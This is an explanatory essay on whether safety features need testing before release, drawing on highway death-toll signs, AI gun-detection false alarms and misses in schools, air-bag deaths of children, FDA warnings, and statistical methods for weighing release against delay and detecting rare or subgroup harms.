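# Whether Safety Features Need Extensive Testing Before Release

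## What a safety feature is and how it can hurt someone

A safety feature is a part, function or rule added to a technology to prevent harm. Examples include seat belts, smoke alarms, warning labels on boxes of pills, filters that stop chatbots from answering certain questions, and hospital software that alerts a doctor when a patient's kidneys seem to be failing. Such features have saved many lives, but some have also injured or killed people they were meant to protect. Engineers, doctors and regulators disagree about how much testing a feature needs before it goes into general use.

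Nearly everyone expects a company to test a new drug for harm before selling it, but hardly anyone expects the same for a warning, a filter or an alarm. This is understandable, because a drug might do almost anything to the body, while a warning only passes on information, and it is not obvious how information about a danger could make anyone less safe.

A safety feature can still hurt people. In 2012, Tennessee began using its electronic highway signs to display the number of road deaths in the state so far that year whenever there was no traffic news to show. Officials hoped the number would make drivers slow down. At least 27 other states followed. In TheScienceBreaker's *The Dark Side of Nudges*, Jonathan Hall and Joshua Madsen write that they could find no earlier attempt to measure whether the messages worked. When they studied the signs in Texas, they found that crashes went up when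 the number was on display.

### The terms

The states skipped pre-deployment evaluation, the systematic testing of a system or feature before it goes into general use. A maker of smoke alarms does this by lighting small fires in a laboratory and also by burning toast, because an alarm can go wrong in two opposite ways. In a false alarm (a false positive, to statisticians), the feature acts when there is no danger, as when burnt toast sets off the alarm. In a miss (a false negative), the feature fails to act when there is danger, as when a sofa smoulders and the alarm stays silent. Making the sensor more sensitive reduces misses but causes more false alarms, and only a better sensor reduces both.

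Net benefit means harms prevented minus harms caused, summed over everyone affected. For the smoke alarm, that is the number of people who wake in time to escape a fire, minus the number who fall downstairs in the dark while hurrying away from a false alarm. Subgroup harm is harm that falls mainly on one group and is hidden by a good average. An alarm with a flashing light for deaf residents may have a net benefit across an apartment block and still trigger a seizure in the one tenant with photosensitive epilepsy.

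### Four routes to harm

Most simply, a safety feature can injure someone directly. Some fire-extinguishing systems flood a closed room with carbon dioxide, and the concentration that puts out a fire is many times the concentration that kills a person. For a propane fire, the minimum is 36 percent, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Carbon Dioxide as a Fire Suppressant*, and at that concentration people can convulse, lose consciousness and die within several seconds. Alarms and time delays give people a chance to leave before the gas is released, so relatively few accidents happen during fires. Most happen while somebody is servicing the system or working near it. On one Navy ship, for example, a worker fixing an overhead light slipped and stepped on the activation valve.

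The EPA found records of 51 incidents from 1975 to the late 1990s, with 72 deaths and 145 injuries. The true numbers may well be higher, since agencies had no duty to report and records of fire deaths rarely list the extinguishing gas. The count also leaves out every discharge that hurt no one, so it cannot show whether the systems do more good than harm.

Reasonable design decisions can combine to cause such a death. OSHA's *Total Flooding Carbon Dioxide (CO2) Fire Extinguishing System*, a bulletin from the US workplace safety regulator, describes an account administrator who was working late in a vault when a security guard looked through a small window, apparently saw nobody, and locked the door. About 25 minutes later the employee, who had apparently tried the phone without success, pulled the fire alarm, which released the gas at once. The employer explained that a person who saw a fire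 was supposed to pull the handle, walk out and close the door, and that the gas would be released only when the door closed. The firm had put the handle inside the vault so that nobody could set off the gas from outside while colleagues were still in there. The design did not allow for someone pulling the handle with the door already shut, and there was no warning label. A tester could have disconnected the gas and found the fault in minutes by pulling the handle with the door open and then with it closed.

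False alarms do harm when people act on them. Schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, AI software that searches images from about 9,500 cameras for guns. On the evening of October 20, 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School who was holding a bag of Doritos. According to Baltimore County Public Schools (2025), the alert went out at 7:04, and safety staff reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. The principal still reported it at 7:17 to the police officer who works with the school, and that officer called the local precinct. Police arrived at 7:23, drew their guns and, as Education Week (2026) reports, handcuffed Allen.

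The human check worked, but the harm happened anyway. Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people had received the alert, and that someone who zoomed in on the image on a phone could overlook the cancellation text, according to The Baltimore Banner. The principal had zoomed in. The district sends alerts to principals only "for awareness purposes". Fewer than 1 percent of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required the police, so the people who run this system routinely dismiss alerts, and students' safety depends on how reliably they do it.

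A miss by itself leaves people where they would have been without the feature. It adds harm when they have relied on the feature and let some other precaution go. In January 2025, the same software failed to detect the pistol of a student who killed a schoolmate and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville. A district spokesperson said that the shooter was too far from the camera, according to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025). Omnilert instead told WPLN News that the district had installed the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one of these in the cafeteria pointed at another part of the room. On either account, a parent who knew only that the school had AI gun detection could easily have thought it gave more protection than it did.

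Neither account shows that anyone at Antioch dropped another precaution because of the software. The district also had secure entrances, shatter-resistant film and school police, so the shooting is good evidence that the software missed the gun but only weak evidence that it created false confidence. A Dallas case from April 2024 is better evidence of false confidence. Education Week reports that a student walked through a school's metal detectors and shot a classmate later that day, and that school police blamed "human error". Everyone inside had some reason to think that a person who had come through the detectors was unarmed.

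The last way a safety feature can hurt someone is by changing how people behave. The best-known example is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Some drivers with anti-lock brakes, for instance, follow the car in front more closely. The added risk usually offsets only a small part of the feature's benefit, but it can occasionally exceed the benefit.

Safety features can also hurt people by distracting them, and the Texas signs are unusually good evidence of this. From August 2012 to May 2021, Texas displayed the death count in only one week each month, the week before its transportation commission met. Because the timing had nothing to do with traffic, the two researchers had something close to an experiment. They compared hourly crashes downstream of the signs in those weeks with crashes in the other weeks, allowing for location, time and weather.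 As a check, they made the same comparison for the period before August 2012, when there were no messages, and found no difference.

*Can behavioral interventions be too salient?* (Hall and Madsen, 2022) estimates that crashes increased by 1.35 percent over the 10 km after a sign during the weeks in question. Signs did not show the death count for the whole week, and the paper's estimate for the message itself is 4.5 percent, comparable to raising the speed limit by 3 to 5 miles per hour. Hall and Madsen think the number takes drivers' attention away from the road. They inferred this from the pattern of crashes and did not observe drivers directly, but the pattern fits their explanation, since the harm was concentrated on complex stretches of road and grew with the number on the sign. Crashes fell where the number was low or the road simple, as Munk School's *‘Nudging’ drivers to death* notes.

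A warning can also drive people away from help. From 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that antidepressants may be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, and it wanted doctors to monitor these patients more closely. *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), a systematic review, identified 34 studies of what followed and kept the 11 that met its design standards. The only one that measured monitoring by doctors found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and marked rises in suicide deaths and psychiatric drug poisonings followed. The reviewers treat these poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School, who has studied the warnings, told Psychiatric News that they had spread "fear and stigma" among young people,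 parents and clinicians.

The FDA warned the whole country at once, so researchers had no similar group of unwarned young patients to compare with, and other changes in those years may explain part of the rise in deaths. The fall in care is easier to attribute to the warnings because it followed them closely and involved the treatment they were about. Public health researchers have a similar worry about compulsory reminders that a chatbot is not human. These reminders might make an isolated user feel more alone, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*.

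### What it means to say that a feature is safe

After the police handcuffed Allen, school officials said that Omnilert was working as intended. After the Antioch shooting, the company said that its system "did not malfunction in any way". Both statements may well be true if "working" means doing what the designers built the feature to do. A detector that flags gun-like shapes in front of its camera meets that standard.

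A gun detector could meet its specification perfectly and still leave students worse off. Whether it does more good than harm overall depends on how often guns appear, how often an alert comes early enough to matter, and how the police respond to the many alerts when there is no gun.

A feature that saves lives overall can still harm an identifiable group. Suppose a feature reaches a million people, 950,000 adults and 50,000 children, and prevents 100 deaths among the adults but causes 10 among the children. It saves 90 lives on balance, so it would look like a success in a study that reported only the total, even though it raised each child's risk of death by 1 in 5,000. Air bags followed this pattern. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates in *Special Crash Investigations* that they had saved 27,022 people by July 2008 and killed more than 290, most of them children.

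People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. If a safety feature leaves no group worse off, its total effect cannot be negative. But a feature can help overall and still leave some group worse off, which people who argue that a feature is obviously beneficial tend to overlook.

A safety feature harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it, so a seat belt that cracks a rib while saving a life does not count as harmful. Showing that a feature harms no individual requires at least showing that it harms no group. Even a large study with a good overall result cannot show this unless it counts outcomes separately for people whom the feature might affect differently, such as infants, tenants with epilepsy or an employee locked in a vault. Researchers therefore have to identify these people beforehand. Separate counts can still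 miss someone who is vulnerable in a way that nobody thought to record, and no finite test can show that a risk is zero, only that it is probably below some figure.

### Positions on testing

One position is that nobody should use a safety feature on the public until tests have shown it to be safe. Branch (2025), in *Handcuffed for Eating Doritos*, objects to schools serving as test sites for unproven AI security tools. One reason is consent, since students cannot easily opt out of the cameras in their own school. The Texas researchers, Hall and Madsen, take the milder view that even seemingly good ideas should be tested before general use. In U of T News' *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find* (2022), Hall says that a well-intentioned policy need not have a good outcome. Their view would allow a limited trial on real roads, while Branch objects to such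 trials on students. Either version would delay release, leaving people without a protection that may turn out to work.

Others would release a feature when its benefit is plain, watch closely, and correct what goes wrong. Some harms appear only in ordinary use, and people in danger now gain nothing from a study that ends in five years. NHTSA presents its handling of the air-bag deaths as a model for future corrections. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (Virginia Division of Legislative Services, 2026) similarly recommends passing new legislation on chatbots and then reviewing its effects.

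This approach works only if someone can see the harm. When a child dies under an air bag in a minor collision, an investigator can tell what happened. But an extra crash a few kilometres past a highway sign looks like any other crash, so investigating individual crashes would not have revealed that the signs were to blame. The signs were in use for about a decade before anyone published an estimate of their effect.

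A third view is that the amount of testing should depend on the stakes and on how easy the feature is to withdraw. Hall points out that ending the sign campaigns is a cheap way to improve road safety, and an operator can blank a sign in moments. Gas pipes in a vault are harder to remove. Medicine warnings are harder to classify, because parents may remember a warning after the FDA deletes it from the label. This approach focuses testing where mistakes would be serious and lasting, but someone has to judge the stakes before the tests are done, and may have little to go on except the intuition that made the highway signs look harmless in 28 states.

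## Weighing the harm of release against the cost of delay

Decision theorists have a standard way to judge the stakes before the tests are done. They list the possible mistakes and multiply the estimated probability of each by its estimated harm to get an expected harm. With a safety feature, someone could adopt one that does more harm than good, which statisticians call a Type I error, or withhold one that would have done more good than harm, which they call a Type II error. Both are errors about the feature as a whole, unlike the false alarms and misses it produces in use. A regulator commits a Type I error, for example, by approving a smoke alarm that kills more people than it saves.

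Suppose a new feature has a 10 percent chance of causing a net 200 deaths a year and a 90 percent chance of saving a net 100 lives a year. Releasing it risks an expected 20 deaths for each year it stays in use, while withholding it leads to an expected 90 deaths a year that it could have prevented. These are the numbers to compare while nobody knows whether the feature will actually save 100 people a year or kill 200.

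### A worked example

Suppose this feature would last ten years before something better replaced it. A regulator could release it and never check its effects. The regulator could also spend the first year testing it and release it only if it helps. Or the regulator could release it immediately, monitor the results, and withdraw it after a year if it proves harmful.

| Policy | Lives saved if the feature helps (90%) | Lives saved if it harms (10%) | Expected lives saved |
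|---|---|---|---|
| Release and never check | 1,000 | −2,000 | 700 |
| Test for a year, then decide | 900 | 0 | 810 |
| Release, withdraw after a year if harmful | 1,000 | −200 | 880 |

Testing for a year before release saves 110 more lives in expectation than releasing the feature untested. People who call the benefit obvious still have a point, because even untested release saves 700 lives in expectation. But the regulator gives up only 90 expected lives by waiting and avoids 200 expected deaths. Health economists make a similar calculation for new treatments. In *An Efficient Method for Computing Expected Value of Sample Information*, the net value of continuing a study is the value of the information it will produce, minus the cost of the study and the health patients may lose while they wait for approval.

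Release with monitoring is best because the public gets all ten years of benefit and at most one year of harm. This result depends on how quickly somebody notices the harm. If noticing takes T years, the policy yields 900 − 20T lives, which is more than 810 only when T is less than 4.5. If it takes about a decade, as it did with the highway signs, monitoring is no better than never checking.

The initial odds matter too. If the chance that the feature helps is 70 percent instead of 90, a year of testing means 70 expected deaths that the feature would have prevented, while each year of unnoticed harm means 60 expected deaths. Releasing first is then better only if monitoring would find the harm within 14 months. Once the chance of harm is above one in three, a year of testing is better even if monitoring would find the harm as fast as testing would. The 90 percent figure is a judgment, and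 officials in 28 states would presumably have given the highway signs at least that chance of helping.

Tests can also last too long. At 90 lives a year, a test of more than about two years and three months would leave the public worse off, on average, than releasing the feature without testing.

### What the example assumes

The test in the example never makes a mistake. Suppose instead that it rejects 10 percent of helpful features and passes 20 percent of harmful ones. Testing first then saves 693 lives, slightly fewer than releasing the feature blindly. Releasing the feature and monitoring it, with the same error rates and a decision after one year, would save 763. A more accurate test usually needs more people or more time, and more time further delays the benefits of helpful features.

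The example also assumes that withdrawing the feature ends the harm at once. If half the harm continued after withdrawal, because people had formed a habit or remembered a frightening warning, release with monitoring would save 790 lives, fewer than testing first. Health economists call release with monitoring "approval with research" and testing first "only in research". According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, waiting may be the only option when a decision is hard to reverse, or when approval would make it harder to collect more data. The FDA's nationwide antidepressant warnings made it harder to collect more data.

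Waiting sometimes provides no new information. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) analyses activities whose effects become known only once they are under way, when they are hard to undo. A competition authority, for example, finds out how a merger works in practice only after the companies have combined. No preliminary test can settle such a case, so the authority has to decide based on what it already knows.

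Finally, the example assumes that somebody will look for harm. Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Regulation and responsible innovation*. In their model, a firm divides limited resources between developing a product and investigating its dangers, and the regulator can investigate only after the product is on sale. If the regulator will allow a product whose harm is unknown, a firm that discovers harm gets only a fine, so it does not look. They find that rules which lead the regulator to make efficient decisions leave firms with no incentive to investigate. This is a theoretical result about firms that care only about profit, but it means that under a policy of "release and monitor", the monitoring can easily never happen unless someone other than the maker does it.

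A regulator can test a product before release and still withdraw it afterward. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018) work out the ideal combination for a decision-maker who learns gradually. The decision-maker keeps testing while confidence in the product stays between two limits, drops the product if confidence falls to the lower limit, and releases it if confidence reaches the upper one. Learning continues after release, and the decision-maker withdraws the product if confidence later falls below a third limit.

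The right limits depend on the product. Henry and colleagues argue for earlier approval when a product would greatly benefit people other than its maker, as with a vaccine in a pandemic, because strict standards discourage firms from testing such products. Actual practice varies widely. They cite an average of twelve years from preclinical testing to approval for American drugs, three to seven for medical devices, and less than two years of tests for the Boeing 737 MAX airliner. They suggest that aviation relies more on the threat of lawsuits after release.

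### How strict a test should be

Choosing a test's pass mark also means choosing how to balance the two errors. A drug trial normally passes a drug only if a useless one would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing as well. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, point out that this convention came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences. They set out to calculate what the pass mark should be for each disease.

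For this they needed a price for each error. They took the harm of rejecting an effective drug to be the severity of the disease it would have treated, which they calculated from US data for 2010:

severity = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years lived with disability are weighted from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for a loss equal to death. Mild anaemia has a weight of 0.005 and terminal cancer without medication 0.519. On this scale, pancreatic cancer has a severity of 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The opposite error, approving a useless drug with side effects, has a severity of 0.07, calculated by putting the national figures for adverse effects of medical treatment into the same formula. So for each patient with pancreatic cancer, rejecting a drug that works is about ten times as bad as approving one that doesn't. For prostate cancer,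 rejecting a drug that works is slightly less bad than approving one that doesn't.

Montazerhodjat and Lo then looked for the threshold and trial size that minimise the total expected harm:

expected harm = p₀ × c₁ × (N × α + n) + p₁ × c₂ × N × (β + γ × n)

Here N is the number of people with the disease and n the number of patients in each half of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting an effective one is β. The two harms are c₁ (0.07) and c₂ (the severity of the disease), while p₀ and p₁ are the chances, before the trial, that the drug is useless or effective, each set at 50 percent. The n that appears by itself is the number of trial patients who take a useless drug. The last term, γ × n, is the harm from delay. Each additional patient in each half of the trial delays an effective drug for everyone, which does 0.004 percent as much harm as never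 having the drug. A stricter approval threshold makes α smaller and β larger. A bigger trial can reduce both, but patients wait longer for the result.

The best threshold was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, with 1,027 patients in each half of the trial, and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer, with 2,414 patients in each half. The usual 2.5 percent is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer. Whether a disease is a cancer matters little, since the best threshold is 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.35 percent for breast cancer. If half of all candidate drugs work, about 22 percent of the drugs approved under a 27.9 percent threshold would be useless, a risk that many people with a fatal and untreatable disease would accept.

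The exact figures depend heavily on the assumed chance that the drug works. Raising it from 50 to 60 percent raises the threshold for pancreatic cancer from 27.9 to 51.2 percent. The version published four years later in the *Journal of Econometrics* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, but reaches the same conclusion.

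The calculation omits factors on both sides. It takes the supply of candidate drugs as given, so it leaves out any that a company never develops because trials are too expensive. *Deadly Overcaution*, from the free-market think tank CEI, cites studies in which the FDA's requirements more than doubled development costs and substantially slowed the arrival of new drugs. The calculation also uses one average figure for side effects, and some drugs are much worse than average. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* reports that most of the drugs that Canadian and American regulators approved early, on incomplete evidence, later got low ratings for therapeutic value. They were also more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems after release. Regulators reserve early approval mostly for drugs that treat grave illnesses, so the comparison is not quite fair, but it is still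 a reason not to assume that faster approval is harmless.

The same reasoning applies to safety features, with the danger people face in place of the disease. A feature that protects against a grave danger with no other remedy should have to pass an easier test than one that, like the highway signs, offers a small improvement at best.

### A forecast about driverless cars

Kalra and Groves (2017), two researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, applied this kind of thinking to driverless cars in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*. Their model estimates road deaths year by year with and without the cars. The user decides how fast the cars spread, how safe they are at first and later, whether older ones can be upgraded, how much extra driving they cause, and how much safer ordinary cars become. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios to compare releasing the cars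 when they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

The 10 percent policy saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions" and in the long term in every combination tested, according to the report passages in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates this with two scenarios. In one, cars that are 10 percent safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and account for 80 percent of driving after 40 years, saving 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they account for 80 percent of driving after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by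 2070.

These results depend on the assumption that early release speeds up improvement. The software learns from experience on the road, so more cars on more roads should make it safer sooner. That is why the early cars reach 90 percent in 2035, five years before the late ones go on sale. Waiting did about as well as early release only if the cars improved quickly without wide use, which the researchers thought implausible. Even then, early release would keep some of its advantage, because drivers take decades to replace their cars and an early release starts that process sooner.

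A more serious limitation is that the comparison leaves out the Type I error, releasing a bad product by mistake. All three policies release cars that really are safer than human drivers, so the forecast weighs a good product now against a better one later. Kalra acknowledged the difficulty, saying "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," according to Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*. The model also leaves out hacking. A 10 percent margin is also thin. If cars that were 10 percent safer per mile did all the driving, and their convenience led people to drive 12 percent more, deaths would go up.

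RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless vehicle company, and said that this had no influence on the work.

Kalra and Groves offered the model as a way to explore assumptions and did not claim to predict how fast the cars would spread. Their 2020 scenario is now out of date. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the driverless-taxi company Waymo, write in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that as of December 2025 only one company had published enough data for a rigorous analysis of its safety record. Most fully driverless vehicles were in commercial fleets. Meanwhile, 39,345 people died on American roads in 2024.

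### The precautionary principle

Many people reject this kind of calculation and hold that, when in doubt, one should avoid the risk. Lawyers call this the precautionary principle, and it has a weak and a strong version. The *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992, contains the weak version. It says that governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The *Wingspread Declaration*, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, contains the strong version. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity.

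The two versions lead to opposite conclusions about safety features. A safety feature is a measure against harm, so by the Rio text's reasoning a government should not wait for full proof before adopting it. But the feature may also threaten health, so under the Wingspread text its maker would first have to show that it is safe.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Doing nothing also creates risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids every option. He thinks people find the principle helpful only because they see some of the risks and overlook others. One cause is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one welcomes an equal gain. People see deaths from a new product as losses, so they give them more weight than the deaths it would have prevented, which they see as missed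 gains.

Other critics make the same complaint, sometimes carelessly. A Hoover Institution essay lists air bags among the technologies with "immense benefits and only minimal risk" that precaution leads people to undervalue. That description is fair for the average passenger but not for children, who made up most of the people air bags killed.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the principle settles who has to produce the evidence rather than forbidding everything. The FDA already works this way with new drugs, and American medicine is not paralysed. Lawmakers could also let the maker win by proving that a product's benefits exceed its costs, which would bring in the trade-offs that Sunstein says the principle ignores. Sachs would not apply the principle to every risk. His main case is industrial chemicals, where American law at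 the time left the government to prove that a substance was dangerous. As a result, he writes, basic toxicity data were missing for the vast majority of chemicals in cookware, toys and other everyday goods.

Sachs answers the charge of paralysis well, but his answer to the harm caused by delay is weaker. In the worked example, requiring the maker to prove the feature safe before release would save 810 lives, 70 fewer than releasing it with good monitoring and 110 more than releasing it with none. For the chemicals Sachs discusses, the realistic alternative was release without monitoring. Figueroa and colleagues also accept bans without proof of harm, but mainly when the expected harm is very large. They count the American ban on thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, as a success for precaution, and the American ban on cyclamate sweeteners as a probable mistake, because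 other countries found little evidence of harm.

### Visible victims and public trust

Critics of the FDA argue that it leans towards caution for reasons that have nothing to do with saving lives. Reporters can find the victims of a bad drug the FDA approves, but families don't know when a child has died because it delayed a good one. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary on Montazerhodjat and Lo's paper, calls the deaths from delay an "invisible graveyard". Nobody can sue the FDA's reviewers, but *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* describes the congressional hearings and television exposés they face when a child dies of a side effect.

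Driverless cars provoke the same disagreement. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compares the cars to a treatment so successful that researchers stop the trial early and give it to everyone. He also quotes an author who thinks that a drug trial with as many deaths would have been halted. Schneier finds both arguments compelling. The second is weaker than it looks, since deaths are a reason to stop a cancer trial only if more patients die than in the comparison group.

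But regulators can reasonably worry more about visible deaths, because the public may react to them by rejecting something useful. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after a single crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She thought the right moment for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect".

The worked example gives a rough idea of how large a backlash would have to be to cancel the advantage of releasing with monitoring, which is expected to save 70 more lives than testing first. Suppose a harmful feature causes a scandal, and people then refuse a later feature that would have saved them. The chance of this is 10 percent, so the advantage disappears if the later feature would have saved 700 people. That is not a large number for a technology that could eventually prevent thousands of deaths a year. But regulators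 can invoke public trust to justify almost any delay, and a long delay does harm whether or not a scandal would have happened.

Reducing total harm may not be enough to keep that trust. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He expects the public to reject such cars despite the lives saved. Comparing expected deaths cannot settle the moral question of whether the public would be right to reject them. Koopman would require the cars to meet several conditions at once, including doing no more harm overall than human drivers and not substantially raising the risk for any identifiable group. The second condition takes longer to check than the first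 because each group has fewer deaths than the whole population.

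## How much testing it takes to rule out a rare harm

The time needed to check a feature for harm depends mainly on how rare the harm is. A harm that affects one user in a million will probably not appear among the first thousand users, but if nobody in a test is harmed, an upper limit on the rate is easy to calculate.

### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a feature has a chance p of injuring someone. The chance that one use is harmless is 1 − p, and the chance that n uses in a row are harmless is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which such a clean record would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

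(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, if 3,000 people use a new smoke alarm and it hurts none of them, the maker can say with 95 percent confidence that it hurts fewer than 1 user in 1,000. Here, 95 percent confidence means that if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher, at most 5 percent of tests this size would end without an injury. For 99 percent confidence, the test would need about 4,600 people and no injuries.

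*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded surgeons of the rule when many were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 100 such operations without a death could still have a death rate of 3 percent.

The rule gives a worst case, which people can easily mistake for an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using it to compare or combine risks. Suppose an old smoke alarm is known to injure 1 user in 5,000. The new one, after its 3,000 harmless uses, has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, so it looks five times as dangerous although it has never hurt anyone. Adding limits is also misleading. If a device has ten parts and each passes 3,000 tests, the ten limits add up to 1 in 100. But if the combined risk were even 1 in 1,000, there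 would be only a 1-in-20 chance of all ten parts passing all their tests.

The example of air bags shows that n may have to be in the millions. Kahane (2006), in *An Evaluation of the 1998-1999 Redesign of Frontal Air Bags*, counted 65 children killed by air bags from 1990 to 1997, in low- or moderate-speed crashes that they would otherwise have survived. Cars with the original passenger air bags were in use for 73.3 million vehicle-years in that time (a vehicle-year is one vehicle in use for one year), so the rate was about 887 deaths per billion vehicle-years. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 3.4 million vehicle-years. A manufacturer would have had to run 100,000 cars for 34 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one such death. With 10,000 cars for one year, the chance would have been less than 1 percent.

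This calculation assumes that the test cars carry children in the front seat as often as family cars do. If employees drove the test cars to work alone, no number of vehicle-years would reveal the problem.

### Harms that look like ordinary misfortunes

An investigator can see that an air bag killed a child, but a highway crash or suicide attempt caused by a safety feature looks like any other. Researchers can find such a harm only by comparing how often it happens with and without the feature, which requires studying many more people.

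For a trial with two equal groups, or arms, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give this approximate formula:

n = [z₁ × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of harm, and p̄ is their average. Usually z₁ is 1.96, which allows a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and z₂ is 0.842, which gives the trial 80 percent power, or an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

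In one large trial of suicide-prevention programmes, 3.27 percent of patients in one arm and 3.92 percent in another harmed themselves. The difference is about one extra person in 150, which a hospital would want to know about. According to the formula, a trial would need about 12,900 people in each arm to detect it. A trial half that size would have a roughly even chance of missing it.

Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed in each arm, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. Even rounding these rates to 3.3 and 3.9 percent raises the number from 12,900 to 15,100. Detecting a doubling from 5 to 10 percent takes about 435 people in each arm, while detecting a doubling from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000.

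Hickey and colleagues point out that a trial may expose some participants to harm unnecessarily if it enrolls more people than it needs, or too few to produce useful evidence. When researchers cannot recruit enough people, they can count several outcomes together, such as deaths and serious injuries, so that there are more events to compare.

### Harms that fall on one group

Suppose now that the same harm, a rise from 3.27 to 3.92 percent, occurs only in a vulnerable 5 percent of users. The researchers still need 12,900 of the vulnerable people in each arm. If they recruit from all users, only one recruit in twenty will be vulnerable, so they need twenty times as many people, or about 258,000 in each arm.

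That assumes they know which group to look at. If they compare only the overall averages, the difference shrinks from 0.65 percentage points to about 0.03, and the trial needs about 4.7 million people in each arm. But if they suspect the group beforehand and recruit only from it, 12,900 in each arm is enough.

The rule of three has the same problem. Of the 3,000 people who used the smoke alarm safely, about 150 would belong to a group that makes up 5 percent of users. The upper limit on the risk of harm for that group is 1 in 50, compared with 1 in 1,000 for users overall.

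Researchers could check every group they can think of, but testing more groups produces more false alarms. If they test 20 separate groups and the feature affects none of them, there is still a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a "significant" difference. A standard correction is to require stronger evidence in each group, but with 20 groups this nearly doubles the number of people needed in each.

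An overall average would have hidden the air-bag deaths. From 1990 to 2003, 33,611 people died in frontal crashes in seats with the original air bags, and by Kahane's count the bag itself killed 233 of them, or 0.7 percent. It killed 78 of the 29,361 drivers who died, about 0.3 percent, but 146 of the 351 children aged 12 and under, or 42 percent, including 27 of the 42 babies under one.

### How far a driverless car would have to drive

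In *Driving to Safety*, published a year before the RAND forecast about driverless cars, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that such cars are safe. They compared the cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They assumed a test fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour.

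| What the test should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 12.5 years (275 million miles) | 2 months (3.9 million miles) | 1 month (1.6 million miles) |
| What the rate is, to within 20 percent | 400 years (8.8 billion miles) | 5.7 years (125 million miles) | 2.3 years (51 million miles) |
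| The rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20 percent lower (80 percent power) | 500 years (11 billion miles) | 7.3 years (161 million miles) | 3 years (65 million miles) |

The figure of 275 million miles comes from the rule of three. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so if the cars caused none, that would be good evidence that they are at least as safe.

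The figure of 8.8 billion miles comes from the number of deaths needed to measure a death rate. A margin of error of 20 percent requires (1.96 ÷ 0.2)², or 96 deaths. By the same formula, the air-bag rate of 887 per billion vehicle-years, which is based on 65 deaths, has a margin of error of about 24 percent.

For the 11 billion miles, Kalra and Paddock used a relative of the formula for two proportions:

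miles = λ × [(1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ)]²

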